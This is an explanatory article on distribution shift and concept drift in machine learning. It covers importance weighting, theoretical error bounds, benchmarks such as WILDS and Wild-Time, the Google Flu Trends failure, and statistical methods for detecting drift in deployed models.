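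Most of this evidence comes from weighting whole classes, which corrects for label shift. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) reproduced the fading effect and then tried covariate shift, merging cats and dogs into "animal" and cars and trucks into "vehicle" and changing the proportions within each class between training and testing. Weighting made almost no difference, but every network, including one trained without any shift, scored about 50.3% on this two-way choice. The networks had hardly learned the task, so the experiment is very weak evidence about weighting.

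### What theory can guarantee

Without labelled examples from deployment, developers would like at least an upper limit on the error to expect. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove one for classifiers with two possible answers. For any model h in a given family,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here S is the training distribution (the "source"), T is the deployment distribution (the "target"), and ε is the error on each. The term d(S, T) measures how different the two sets of inputs look to models in the family. To calculate it, take any two models and compare how often they disagree with each other on S and on T. The largest difference that any pair can produce, doubled, is d. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error on S and T that a single model in the family could achieve. (When developers estimate d from samples, the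 bound has one more term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

The proof compares h with the model h* that achieves this smallest total:

1. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most the error of h* plus their rate of disagreement.
2. Their rate of disagreement in deployment is at most their rate in training plus ½ d, by the definition of d.
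3. Their rate of disagreement in training is at most the sum of their training errors.

Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of h* sum to λ.

The bound can be very loose. In the example of types A and B, suppose the family includes two models that disagree on every A and on no B. They disagree on 90% of training inputs and 10% of deployment inputs, so ½ d is 80%. Suppose some model in the family has an error of 1% on each type, so λ is at most 2%. The bound is then 3.8% + 80% + 2% = 85.8%, while the true error is 18.2%.

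Developers can estimate a closely related distance from unlabelled inputs by fitting a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs, as they would to estimate importance weights. If the best classifier in the family is wrong a fraction e of the time, the distance is 2(1 − 2e), which is zero when that classifier does no better than chance. They cannot estimate λ without labels from deployment, so they have to assume it is small, meaning that some model in the family would do well on both distributions.

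That assumption is essential even when no right answer changes. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) construct a case with evenly spaced points on a line in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. The training data contain only odd-numbered points, for which the right answer is always 0, and deployment contains only even-numbered points, for which it is always 1. Each model in the family answers 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. No point has two answers, so this counts as covariate shift. The two sets of points are spread almost identically along the line, so d is tiny. But a model that answers 0 everywhere is perfect in training and always wrong in deployment.

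The case is artificial, but it exposes a weakness in the idea of covariate shift. When the inputs are whole emails or photographs, almost none of them appear in both the training and the deployment data, so we can't compare identical inputs to see whether their right answers have changed. The same paper proves that weighting the training inputs to resemble the deployment inputs can help greatly in one task and do serious harm in another, even though the training data look the same in both.

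### Measuring shift when the inputs do not overlap

Some later bounds replace λ with a direct measure of how much the right answers differ between training and deployment, averaged over the inputs. Chen and Xia proved that such a measure is arbitrary when the supports do not match. If the QR-code emails, which could not have occurred in training, make up 5% of deployment, the average difference can vary by up to 5 percentage points, depending on the probability of spam one assumes for them in training. No amount of training data can determine that probability, so nobody can estimate the measure.

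Chen and Xia's repair uses optimal transport, which treats a probability distribution as a pile of sand. They look for the cheapest plan for moving the training pile into the shape of the deployment pile, where the cost is the distance each grain travels. A small additional penalty ensures that there is only one best plan. The total cost of the plan measures covariate shift. The plan also pairs each deployment input with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and the average difference between the right answers within these pairs measures concept shift. The QR-code email might be paired with training emails that consist of a picture and a few words. Their bound is

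ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + a · (covariate shift) + b · (concept shift)

where a depends on how quickly the model's output and the loss can change as the input changes, and b on how quickly the loss changes with the right answer. Unlike the bound with λ, it also covers tasks with many classes and tasks where the answer is a number.

This makes the measure well defined, but it can also make the measure count part of a covariate shift as concept shift. Suppose every A is legitimate mail and every B is spam, both before and after the shift. To turn a 90/10 mix into a 10/90 mix, the plan must pair A with B for 80% of the mass, and the right answers differ in all of those pairs. The measure of concept shift is then 0.8, although no right answer has changed. It agrees with the ordinary measure when the inputs have the same distribution in training and deployment (and the extra penalty is zero).

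Chen and Xia tested the bound on three practical tasks:

- The first was to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure. They trained on 60 enzyme families and tested on 120 others. The bound was generally just above the actual error, and concept shift contributed much of it.
- In the second, a network classified handwritten digits whose colours are a misleading clue. The bound followed the test error closely as training went on.
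- In the third, a network recognised objects in different artistic styles. The bound was much higher than the actual error but rose and fell with it.

They conclude that a large concept shift between enzyme families explains why thousands of contestants failed to predict the temperatures well. But their measure can mix the two kinds of shift, so the result does not prove that the same input would have a different right answer in another family. The method also needs labelled examples from deployment, which a developer could use to measure the error directly, so it is more useful for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one.

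### How large the drops are in practice

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) was an influential attempt to measure the harm from realistic shifts. The benchmark contains ten datasets in which the training and test data come from different hospitals, cameras, places or users. The table shows how standard models of the time scored on six of them. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for the animal photographs, where the score is an average over species that also accounts for false alarms.

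| Task | What differs in the shifted test | Comparison score | Score under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Wheat heads in photographs of fields | Place and time | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Toxic online comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
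| Code completion | Code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 |

These gaps do not measure the harm a typical shift does, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance. They also list realistic shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including recognizing objects for self-driving cars in new locations and rating Yelp reviews written by new users or in later years.

The size of a gap also depends on the score used for comparison. In the example of types A and B, the error rose by 14.4 points. Suppose that a model trained on the deployment mix would still get 4% of the A inputs and 12% of the B inputs wrong, an error of 11.2%. Then only 7 of the 14.4 points come from training on the wrong mix, and the other 7.4 arise because B is harder. To separate these effects, Koh and colleagues recommend testing both models on the same deployment data, so that only their training data differs.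 They did this for the wheat and satellite images, so those gaps of 13.7 and 16.3 points are good evidence of harm from the shift. For the tissue slides, the comparison score comes from held-out images from the training hospitals, so part of the gap could reflect harder slides at the new hospital. For the online comments, the comparison score is the average over all comments, so the gap measures how unevenly the model performs across groups.

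Nor are all of these pure covariate shifts. Two hospitals might label the same slide differently, for example, which would change P(y|x) as well.

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed to make models robust to such shifts. On most datasets, none of them clearly beat ordinary training, and some did much worse. The main exception was the online comments, where a method that focuses on the worst-performing group raised accuracy for that group from 56% to 70%. Pretraining on more varied data may also make models more robust.

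*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, holds more of the conditions constant. It divides about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company, into training and test sets in different ways. The models had to predict where vehicles would go next. With a random division, the average error in the predicted final position was only 0.6% higher on the test scenes than on held-out scenes from the training distribution. It was 11% higher when the test set contained the scenes with the most safety-relevant interactions, and 13% higher when it contained unfamiliar road layouts. The error was 21% higher when the test set contained the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, after those road users had been removed.

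The test on road layouts is the most informative, because the unfamiliar roads were mostly simple and straight. A basic model given only the vehicle's own past path did 5% better on them, which suggests that the scenes were not inherently harder. The four full models, which are also given the map and the other vehicles, did between 8% and 37% worse. All four were trained on the same scenes, so the harm from a shift depends on the model as well as on what the data lack. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per division, however, so small differences between models could be due to chance. In the test on irrelevant road users, the basic model also did 12% worse, so harder scenes may explain part of that drop. Because the scenes are recordings, these tests leave out any changes in the inputs that a model would cause by driving.

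### Adapting to the new inputs

Developers can also use test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to new inputs as they arrive, without waiting for labels. Many image networks rescale their internal signals using averages from the training data. The simplest form of test-time adaptation recalculates those averages on the new images, which can compensate for a camera that makes every picture darker. Tent, a method from 2021, also adjusts a few of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. It reduced errors on photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar damage.

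Confidence is an unreliable guide, though, because a network can become perfectly confident by giving the same answer to every image. Each bad adjustment also affects the predictions that guide the next one. In *RDumb* (2023), Ori Press and colleagues tested adaptation methods on long streams of images with slowly changing damage. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a network that never adapted. Resetting an adapting network to its original state at regular intervals worked as well as the leading methods or better. A reset discards the accumulated errors, but also anything useful the network had learned about its new surroundings.

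## What happens when the right answers change?

Importance weights and test-time adaptation rely on the old examples still being correct. Under concept drift, some of them no longer are, so a model trained on them learns answers that are now wrong.

Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers and is right 95% of the time when it goes into use. Each month the right answer changes, for good, on 2% of the inputs not yet affected, and the changes fall equally on inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong. After t months, a share 0.98ᵗ of the inputs still have their old answer, and the model is right about 95% of those. On the rest it is right only where it used to be wrong, which is 5% of the time. Its accuracy is therefore

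0.95 · 0.98ᵗ + 0.05 · (1 − 0.98ᵗ)

| Months in use | Inputs whose answer has changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 93.2% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 84.7% |
| 12 | 21.5% | 75.6% |
| 24 | 38.4% | 60.4% |
| 36 | 51.7% | 48.5% |

After three years the model is less accurate than a coin toss, though its inputs look the same. It also gives the same answers with the same confidence as on its first day. Gama and colleagues note that methods for handling this kind of drift therefore typically rely on feedback about whether the predictions were right.

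Reweighting the old data cannot repair this. The mix of inputs has not changed, so every importance weight is 1 and weighted training returns the same model. Other weights do no better. Take an input whose right answer was always 0 and is now always 1. Each old example of it contributes w · loss(f(x), 0) to the training loss, and for any positive weight w the best prediction is still 0. A weight of zero removes the example but puts nothing in its place. If the old data contain both answers to the same input, developers could give more weight to the examples with the answer that has become more common, but they would usually need new labels to know which one that is. (Pure label shift is an exception, because it changes the mix of inputs in a way that can reveal the new proportions.)

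Retraining on new labels solves the problem. If the developers labelled fresh inputs and retrained the model every month, and each retraining restored its accuracy to 95%, accuracy would never fall below 93.2%. They could use any recent sample, because the right answer would have changed that month for about 200 of every 10,000 inputs.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Concept drift can be sudden, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. It can also be slow, as when a sensor wears out and becomes less accurate. Gama and colleagues call this slow pattern incremental, and reserve "gradual" for a change in which the old and new answers alternate for a while. In their example, a house-hunter who starts planning a holiday may keep going back to news about houses. In recurring drift, old answers become right again, as happens in fashion. A single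 odd sensor reading is not drift, and a model should ignore it.

Hospitals can cause sudden drift by changing how they work. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a study of emergency admissions during COVID-19, describes how a new procedure can change outcomes for patients who arrive in much the same condition as earlier ones.

The form of the drift determines how useful old data are. After a sudden change, all the old examples of the affected inputs are misleading, and developers have to wait for new ones. In slow drift, last month's examples are still nearly right. In recurring drift, examples from years ago may be better than last month's. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) describes programs built for this case, which learn from a window of recent examples but also store the rules they learned earlier and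 reuse any that fit the new examples. Old data can therefore help when the world returns to an earlier state, provided that something identifies which state it is.

Shortening the window removes outdated examples but can leave too few to learn from. This trade-off limits the speed of drift that any learner can follow. Widmer and Kubat describe a theoretical result by Helmbold and Long for two simple families of rules. If the error is to stay below ε, the share of inputs whose right answer changes with each new example cannot exceed a constant times ε²/n, where n is the number of input variables.

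A rough argument explains the formula. A learner needs about n/ε examples to bring its error down to ε. If a share Δ of the answers changes with each example, then a share of about Δ · n/ε will have changed by the time the learner has collected enough. That share has to be less than ε, so Δ has to be less than ε²/n. Halving the error therefore requires the drift to be four times slower. If the right answer to everything flips at random after each example, no learner can do better than guessing.

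### Drift from a missing variable

Widmer and Kubat trace much concept drift to a "hidden context", a variable that affects the right answer but is missing from the data. Mild weather, for example, means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa. In another of their examples, a program had to learn when a computer in a cluster was overloaded. Its only inputs were the lengths of the processor and disk queues, but what those lengths meant depended on the kind of work the computers were doing, which kept changing.

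Write c for the missing variable. Then

P(y|x) = Σ P(c|x) · P(y|x, c)

where the sum runs over the possible values of c. Even if P(y|x, c) never changes, P(y|x) will change whenever P(c|x) does.

This could explain the drift in the one-word spam filter, where the share of spam among emails containing "invoice" fell from 80% to 20%. Suppose that 95% of these emails are spam when the sender is unknown, but only 5% are when the sender is a known supplier. In the training data, five in six of the emails come from unknown senders, so the share of spam is 5/6 × 95% + 1/6 × 5% = 80%. When more suppliers start to bill by email, only one in six comes from an unknown sender, and the share falls to 20%. The share of spam within each group has not changed. A filter that also had data on whether the sender was known would need no retraining, because the best rule for these emails (block unknown senders,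 deliver known ones) stays the same.

The right remedy therefore depends on the cause. In case studies on predicting employment from US census data, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) considers reweighting existing data, finding and recording a missing variable, and collecting new data from where the model is used. The last two cost more, so it helps to know in advance whether reweighting will work.

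### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating flu levels in the United States from people's searches. *Social media*, an article on tools for monitoring outbreaks, describes how the company compared 50 million common search queries with Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) figures on the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google then fitted a linear model to the 45 queries that matched best. Its estimates were available one to two weeks before the CDC's figures, and early reports put their accuracy at 97%.

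The model then failed twice. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, it missed the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic in 2009. In the 2012–13 season it overestimated the amount of flu and put the peak three weeks late. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) cites a report from February 2013 that the model's estimates were more than double the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues also found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, as quoted in BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?* Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

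A common explanation for the high estimates is that the model left out news coverage, which led healthy people to search for flu too. The model related the log odds that a search was about flu to the log odds that a doctor visit was for a flu-like illness. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two rise one for one, and that news coverage doubles the odds of a flu-related search while the number of sick people stays the same. The model's estimate of the odds of a flu-like illness would then double too, so if the true share of visits were 3%, the estimate would be 5.8%. Searches for illnesses with similar symptoms may also have contributed.

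*Google Flu Trends Spatial Variability Validated Against Emergency Department Influenza-Related Visits* reports that changed search habits, along with the pandemic's unusual timing, are also the usual explanation for the 2009 error. But the 2009 estimates were too low, so no single fixed adjustment would have corrected both errors.

In September 2009 Google rebuilt the model with data from the start of the pandemic. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that the new version tracked the second wave better. Lazer and colleagues calculate that combining a continually recalibrated model with the CDC's latest figures, though delayed, would have given substantially better estimates than either alone. Those figures arrived every week, so the main fault behind the later overestimates was that Google made too little use of data it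 already had. The first wave of 2009 is a harder case, because the model had no earlier pandemic to learn from.

### How much accuracy do models lose over time?

Like blindspots, drift doesn't show up on ordinary test sets, because their examples come from the same years as the training data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) takes up an argument by the makers of TabReD, a benchmark of industrial data, that all tabular data have a date and that developers should test models on data from after the training period.

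In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) did this for six tasks from five datasets. They trained models on earlier years with 13 methods, including ordinary training, and tested them on later years. The table's first two columns of scores are for ordinary training, and the last is for whichever method did best. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for deaths in hospital, where the score is the probability that the model ranks a patient who died as more at risk than one who survived.

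| Task | Training years (held-out data) | Later years | Later years, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of pupils in yearbook photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Topic of a news story, from its headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Subject of a scientific paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

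Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but the figures in the table give a smaller average of 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original score. The best method for one task was rarely the best for another, and none eliminated the drop. That failure is unsurprising if the right answers had changed, because none of the methods received labelled examples from the later years.

Yao and colleagues only accepted datasets on which performance dropped substantially, so the benchmark does not show how much performance models usually lose. It also does not separate concept drift from other shifts, though the right answers clearly changed in some cases. The phrase "neural network attack" used to be typical of papers on computer security and later became more common in machine learning, so the same words in a title came to suggest a different subject.

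*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) criticises most benchmarks of this kind for measuring only snapshots of performance at different dates. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) took many more snapshots by training each model on all the data up to a given date, testing it on every later period, and repeating this for a series of dates. On yearbook photographs from 1905 to 2013, the most accurate models lost the most accuracy. Two convolutional networks, which detect local patterns such as details around the eyes, fell from about 93% to 79%. The smallest of the simple networks, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, fell by only 7 points, from 69% to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti also tested large networks that other developers had already trained on varied images, changing only the final layer. These lost 8 to 10 points.

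Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate are often the first to lose their meaning. But the convolutional networks were still far more accurate on later years. They had also started further above the roughly 50% accuracy that guessing gives on this task. They lost about 32% of that lead over guessing, while the smallest simple network lost about 37% of its own. A small drop in accuracy can therefore just mean that a model had not learned much to begin with.

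Some tasks barely drift. When Holzinger and Colletti had models sort scientific papers into seven subjects, most lost only about 3 points in later years on a score similar to the one for deaths in hospital. In *Wild-Time*, models that had to choose among 172 subjects from the title alone lost 8 points of accuracy. The two scores are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that performance declines more slowly when categories are broad.

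### The ageing test

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for drift in data that seemed stable. They used 32 datasets: departure delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. On each they tried four kinds of model (linear regression, a random forest, boosted decision trees and a neural network), which makes 128 pairs of model and dataset. For each pair they simulated a large number of deployments, 20,000 in their design:

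1. They chose a random launch date and trained the model on the year of data before it.
2. They measured its mean squared error on test data from the time of training.
3. They chose a random age for the model, from zero up to half the length of the dataset, and measured its error on data from that much later.
4. They divided the later error by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that the error has doubled.

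Plotting these ratios against age shows how a typical model of that kind gets worse, regardless of when its developers launched it. Vela and colleagues found deterioration in 91% of the pairs. Some models got worse slowly, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors widened. Errors in models of airport delays and waiting times also rose and fell over the year, even though the data had no visible seasonal pattern.

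Vela and colleagues argue that drift in the data may trigger this ageing but cannot fully explain it. Their best evidence is a dataset on which a neural network broke down after a year while linear regression stayed accurate. But a fixed model's expected error depends only on the model and the distribution of the data it receives, so it cannot change unless that distribution does. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, but slower changes, or changes in how the inputs relate to that quantity, could still have occurred. A better reading of their result is that the same small drift can leave one model accurate and make another fail.

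The 91% covers only the model-dataset pairs in the study, not all deployed AI systems. All the models predicted numbers, and each learned from a single year of data. Airports and stocks made up 26 of the 32 datasets, and pairs from the same industry are likely to behave alike. Vela and colleagues also give no threshold for how much worse a model had to get to count, so the figure may include small declines in performance.

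### Why tables of data are especially vulnerable

None of these studies measures how much of the performance loss comes from changed answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured this in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* for tabular data such as census records, mostly for models trained in one place and used in another. They tested each model on a third mix of inputs, mainly ones that occur often in both places.

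Suppose a model trained in California has an error of 15% there. On the shared mix, its error is 17% with Californian answers and 25% with Puerto Rican ones. On Puerto Rico's own mix, its error is 26%. Only the answers change between 17% and 25%, so 8 of the 11 points come from the change in P(y|x) and the other 3 from the change in P(x).

Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of places or periods in which accuracy dropped by more than 8 points. In 87% of them, changed answers accounted for more than half of the drop (their introduction gives 80%). When they moved a model of taxi journeys from New York to Bogotá, accuracy fell by 16 points, entirely because of changed answers. Changed answers also accounted for 89% of the drop when they moved an income-prediction model from California to Puerto Rico. The answers in Puerto Rico differed most for people with degrees who worked in business,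 management and education.

They suspect missing variables are the reason. A row of census data leaves out much of what determines a person's income, such as the state of the local economy. A photograph usually contains everything a person needs to label it, so the same picture should get the same label anywhere unless the labelling is careless. Concept drift should therefore be rarer in image recognition, where much of the research on distribution shift has taken place.

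However, these results are mainly about differences between places, and may not apply to changes over time. In the one comparison over time that Liu and colleagues highlight, a model that predicts who has public health insurance lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and changed answers accounted for only 13% of that loss. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to assume that old tabular models fail mainly because of concept drift.

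*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) expands the study to eight datasets and 45 methods. Changes in P(y|x) were still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, emphasise a different pattern across 15 tasks, which they chose because accuracy changed measurably. Accuracy fell by 1 to 34 points, and a model's original accuracy and the change in how common each answer was together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift. The two findings are compatible, because a change in the proportions of the answers usually changes P(y|x) as well. But training methods designed for label shift did not remove the pattern, so the change in proportions alone may not explain it fully.

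A few new labels can help where robust training does not. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned census records into text, used a language model to convert the text into numbers, and trained a small network on those numbers. They then applied networks trained in one US state to another. On the health insurance task, further training on 32 labelled people from the new state improved performance by an average of 1.2 points over 2,550 pairs of states, and by 5.4 points over the 500 worst pairs. Adding Wikipedia's description of each state's economy improved performance by another 1.4 points on average, which is modest evidence that some of the missing information can come from outside the table.

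## How can drift be detected in a deployed model?

Monitoring aims to show when a model needs attention. Without it, a developer who retrains every month pays for new labels even when nothing has changed, and one who waits for complaints may run a failing model for a long time. What a monitor can detect depends on the data it receives. A rain forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but many developers see only their model's inputs and predictions.

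### When the right answers arrive

If the right answers arrive, developers can watch the error rate. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection*, does this in four steps:

1. After each case i, calculate the model's error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. Keep a record of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest. Call them p_min and s_min.
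3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2 · s_min, issue a warning and start storing the new cases.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3 · s_min, declare drift and train a new model on the cases stored since the warning. If the error rate falls back first, treat the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a model has made 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and p + s is at its lowest. Then p is 5% and s is about 0.7%, which puts the warning level at 6.4% and the drift level at 7.1%. If the error rate on new cases jumps to 8%, DDM will issue a warning after about 330 of them and declare drift after about 1,030, ignoring chance fluctuations. If the change had come after 10,000 cases, DDM would have needed about 1,740 new cases to declare drift, because it averages the new errors over a longer record.

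On eight artificial datasets, DDM always lowered a neural network's final error, in one case from 49% to 2%. It made little difference to a perceptron, a simpler model. A test on real data used decision trees to predict price movements in an Australian electricity market. For the last day, the error was 18.7% when the tree was trained on all the data, 12.5% when it was trained on the last year, and 10.4% when it was trained on the cases DDM selected. But a day contains only 48 cases, so the last two results differ by a single error. For the last week, which has 336 cases, the error was 19.9% with DDM, compared with 23.5% and 24.7% for the two alternatives.

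Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) present a method called ADWIN in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. ADWIN keeps a variable-length window of recent results and compares the older part with the newer part. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The window therefore shrinks when ADWIN detects a change and grows when it detects none. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on the rates of false alarms and missed changes. Even so, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) report that current error-rate detectors miss few changes but still tend to raise many false alarms.

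### How many labels a monitor needs

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, so its error rate rises from p₀ = 5% to p₁ = 8%. Its developers want an 80% chance of noticing, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. A handbook from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula for the number of labelled cases they need:

N = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

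The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Here the formula gives

N = [(1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.271) / 0.03]² ≈ 383

A recommended correction for small samples raises this to 416. Smaller falls take far more cases to detect, about 3,100 for a fall from 95% to 94%.

The formula assumes that the developers run the test once. If they repeat it every month on fresh cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Making each test stricter would reduce false alarms, but it would also make each test less likely to detect a real fall.

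*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that developers can check after every case. Before launch, they use held-out data to calculate an upper limit U on the model's original error. After launch, they update a lower limit L on its current error with each new label. With high probability, L never exceeds the true error, however long the monitoring lasts. The alarm goes off when L exceeds U plus a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. If the model's error has not risen by more than the tolerance, the alarm can only go off when one of the two limits is wrong. Developers choose the limits so that the total probability of such an error is at most, say, 5%.

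This guarantee holds even if the data keep changing, but the test then monitors the average error since launch. Suppose a model's error is 5% for ten months and 15% from then on. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average takes another ten months to exceed the threshold. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and responding to the first alarm from any of them. False alarms will then occur eventually, but developers can set a minimum for the average time before the first one.

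### When only the inputs are visible

Even without labels, developers can compare the inputs a model receives after launch with those it received before. A two-sample test calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, can compare a spam filter's scores on two sets of emails. It calculates the share of emails in each set that fall below every possible score, and its result is the largest difference between the two shares. If 70% of the old emails but only 60% of this week's score below 0.5, the result is at least 0.10. With 1,000 emails in each set, chance produces a result above about 0.06 only 5% of the time, so a result of 0.10 or more indicates a shift. With 50 emails in each set, that threshold rises to about 0.27, and the test will probably miss the change.

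Photographs are harder to compare because each consists of thousands of numbers. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tried several ways of condensing images before testing them, using handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The best method overall was to run the images through a classifier already trained for the task and apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each of its output probabilities, with the 5% significance threshold divided by the number of tests to limit false alarms. This method detected 47% of the simulated shifts with 50 images from deployment, 65% with 500 and 79% with 10,000. These averages depend on which shifts were simulated, and the rates for individual shifts varied widely.

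| Simulated shift | 50 images | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong noise | 53% | 83% | 100% |
| Moderate rotation, displacement and zoom | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Removal of images from one class | 7% | 33% | 70% |

A common alternative is to train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, as is done to estimate importance weights, and test whether it does better than chance. This method detected 21% of the shifts with 100 images and 67% with 10,000.

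### Alarms at harmless changes

An input monitor can detect a real change that does no harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and gave it photographs from the other side. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also detected a harmless shift in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, whose sixes lean slightly further to the right in the original training set than in the original test set.

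Larger samples make such alarms more common. With 100,000 emails in each set, the spam filter's Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would report any difference above about 0.006, which is too small to matter in most uses. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) points out that false alarms create work even when nobody retrains the model, because someone has to label new cases to find out whether the change matters.

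How large a change looks to a person is also a poor guide to how much it harms a model's accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits in several ways and monitored a network's errors. Only moving the digit within the image consistently did serious harm, though to a person this is arguably the mildest change.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a check that needs fewer labels. Developers can label only the inputs that the second classifier most confidently identifies as new, then count how many the model gets wrong. In the researchers' experiments, this required labeling between one in 1,000 and one in 100 inputs. Because the check measures accuracy only on the least familiar inputs, it may overstate the overall loss of accuracy.

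### Silence when only the answers change

Input monitors can also miss the most important changes. They would not have detected the concept drift that made the one-word spam filter wrong about most of the emails it blocked, or the drift that changed 2% of the right answers each month until another model was less accurate than a coin toss.

No monitor that receives only inputs can distinguish drift that leaves the inputs unchanged from no drift at all. Even if all the right answers change, the monitor receives the same data as before, so it raises alarms equally often. If its false-alarm rate without drift is 5%, its chance of detecting the drift is also 5%. Monitoring the model's predictions or confidence does not help, because a fixed model calculates both from the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise counts drift as detectable without labels only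 if the inputs change too.

Label-free methods therefore need an assumption that connects the inputs to the answers. If they assume pure label shift, for example, they can detect it from the model's predictions. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that most label-free detectors assume more loosely that P(x) and P(y|x) tend to change together. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks estimates of the model's error instead of the inputs, and aims to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. Its guarantee against false alarms depends on how good those estimates are, and developers need labels to check that.

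### Checking inputs one at a time

A two-sample test needs a batch of inputs and works badly if few of them are unusual. When only 10% of the images in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments had been altered, the best method detected the shift 24% of the time with 50 images and 66% of the time with 10,000. Out-of-distribution detection checks each input separately, so a system can ask a person or decline to answer. A simple version flags an input if the classifier's highest class probability is below a threshold. Other versions measure disagreement between several copies of the model, or train the model with examples of unfamiliar inputs.

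Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a self-driving car built for Europe to illustrate what such a detector has to find. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the conditions the makers designed the car for. A rare European sign lies inside those conditions, but the training images may include too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it, even though the data were adequate. A detector that looks for inputs unlike the training data would not be expected to flag that last sign.

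A threshold on confidence fails whenever the model is confidently wrong, as with the harmless newsletter that the earlier spam filter rated 99.99% likely to be spam. Most alarms can also be false when out-of-distribution inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is out-of-distribution, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of ordinary inputs. In a million inputs, it will correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. The detector will also miss any shift made up of familiar inputs, such as the spam filter's move to the accounts department.

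### Late, costly and missing labels

Labels solve most of these problems, but they may come too late. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default within a year, and it makes 200 loans a month. On 1 January the economy changes and the model's error rate rises from 5% to 8%. The bank needs the outcomes of about 380 affected loans to notice the change. It will have made that many loans by the end of February, but it has to wait another year for their outcomes. By then it will have made 2,800 loans with the outdated model and about 84 more mistakes than it expected.

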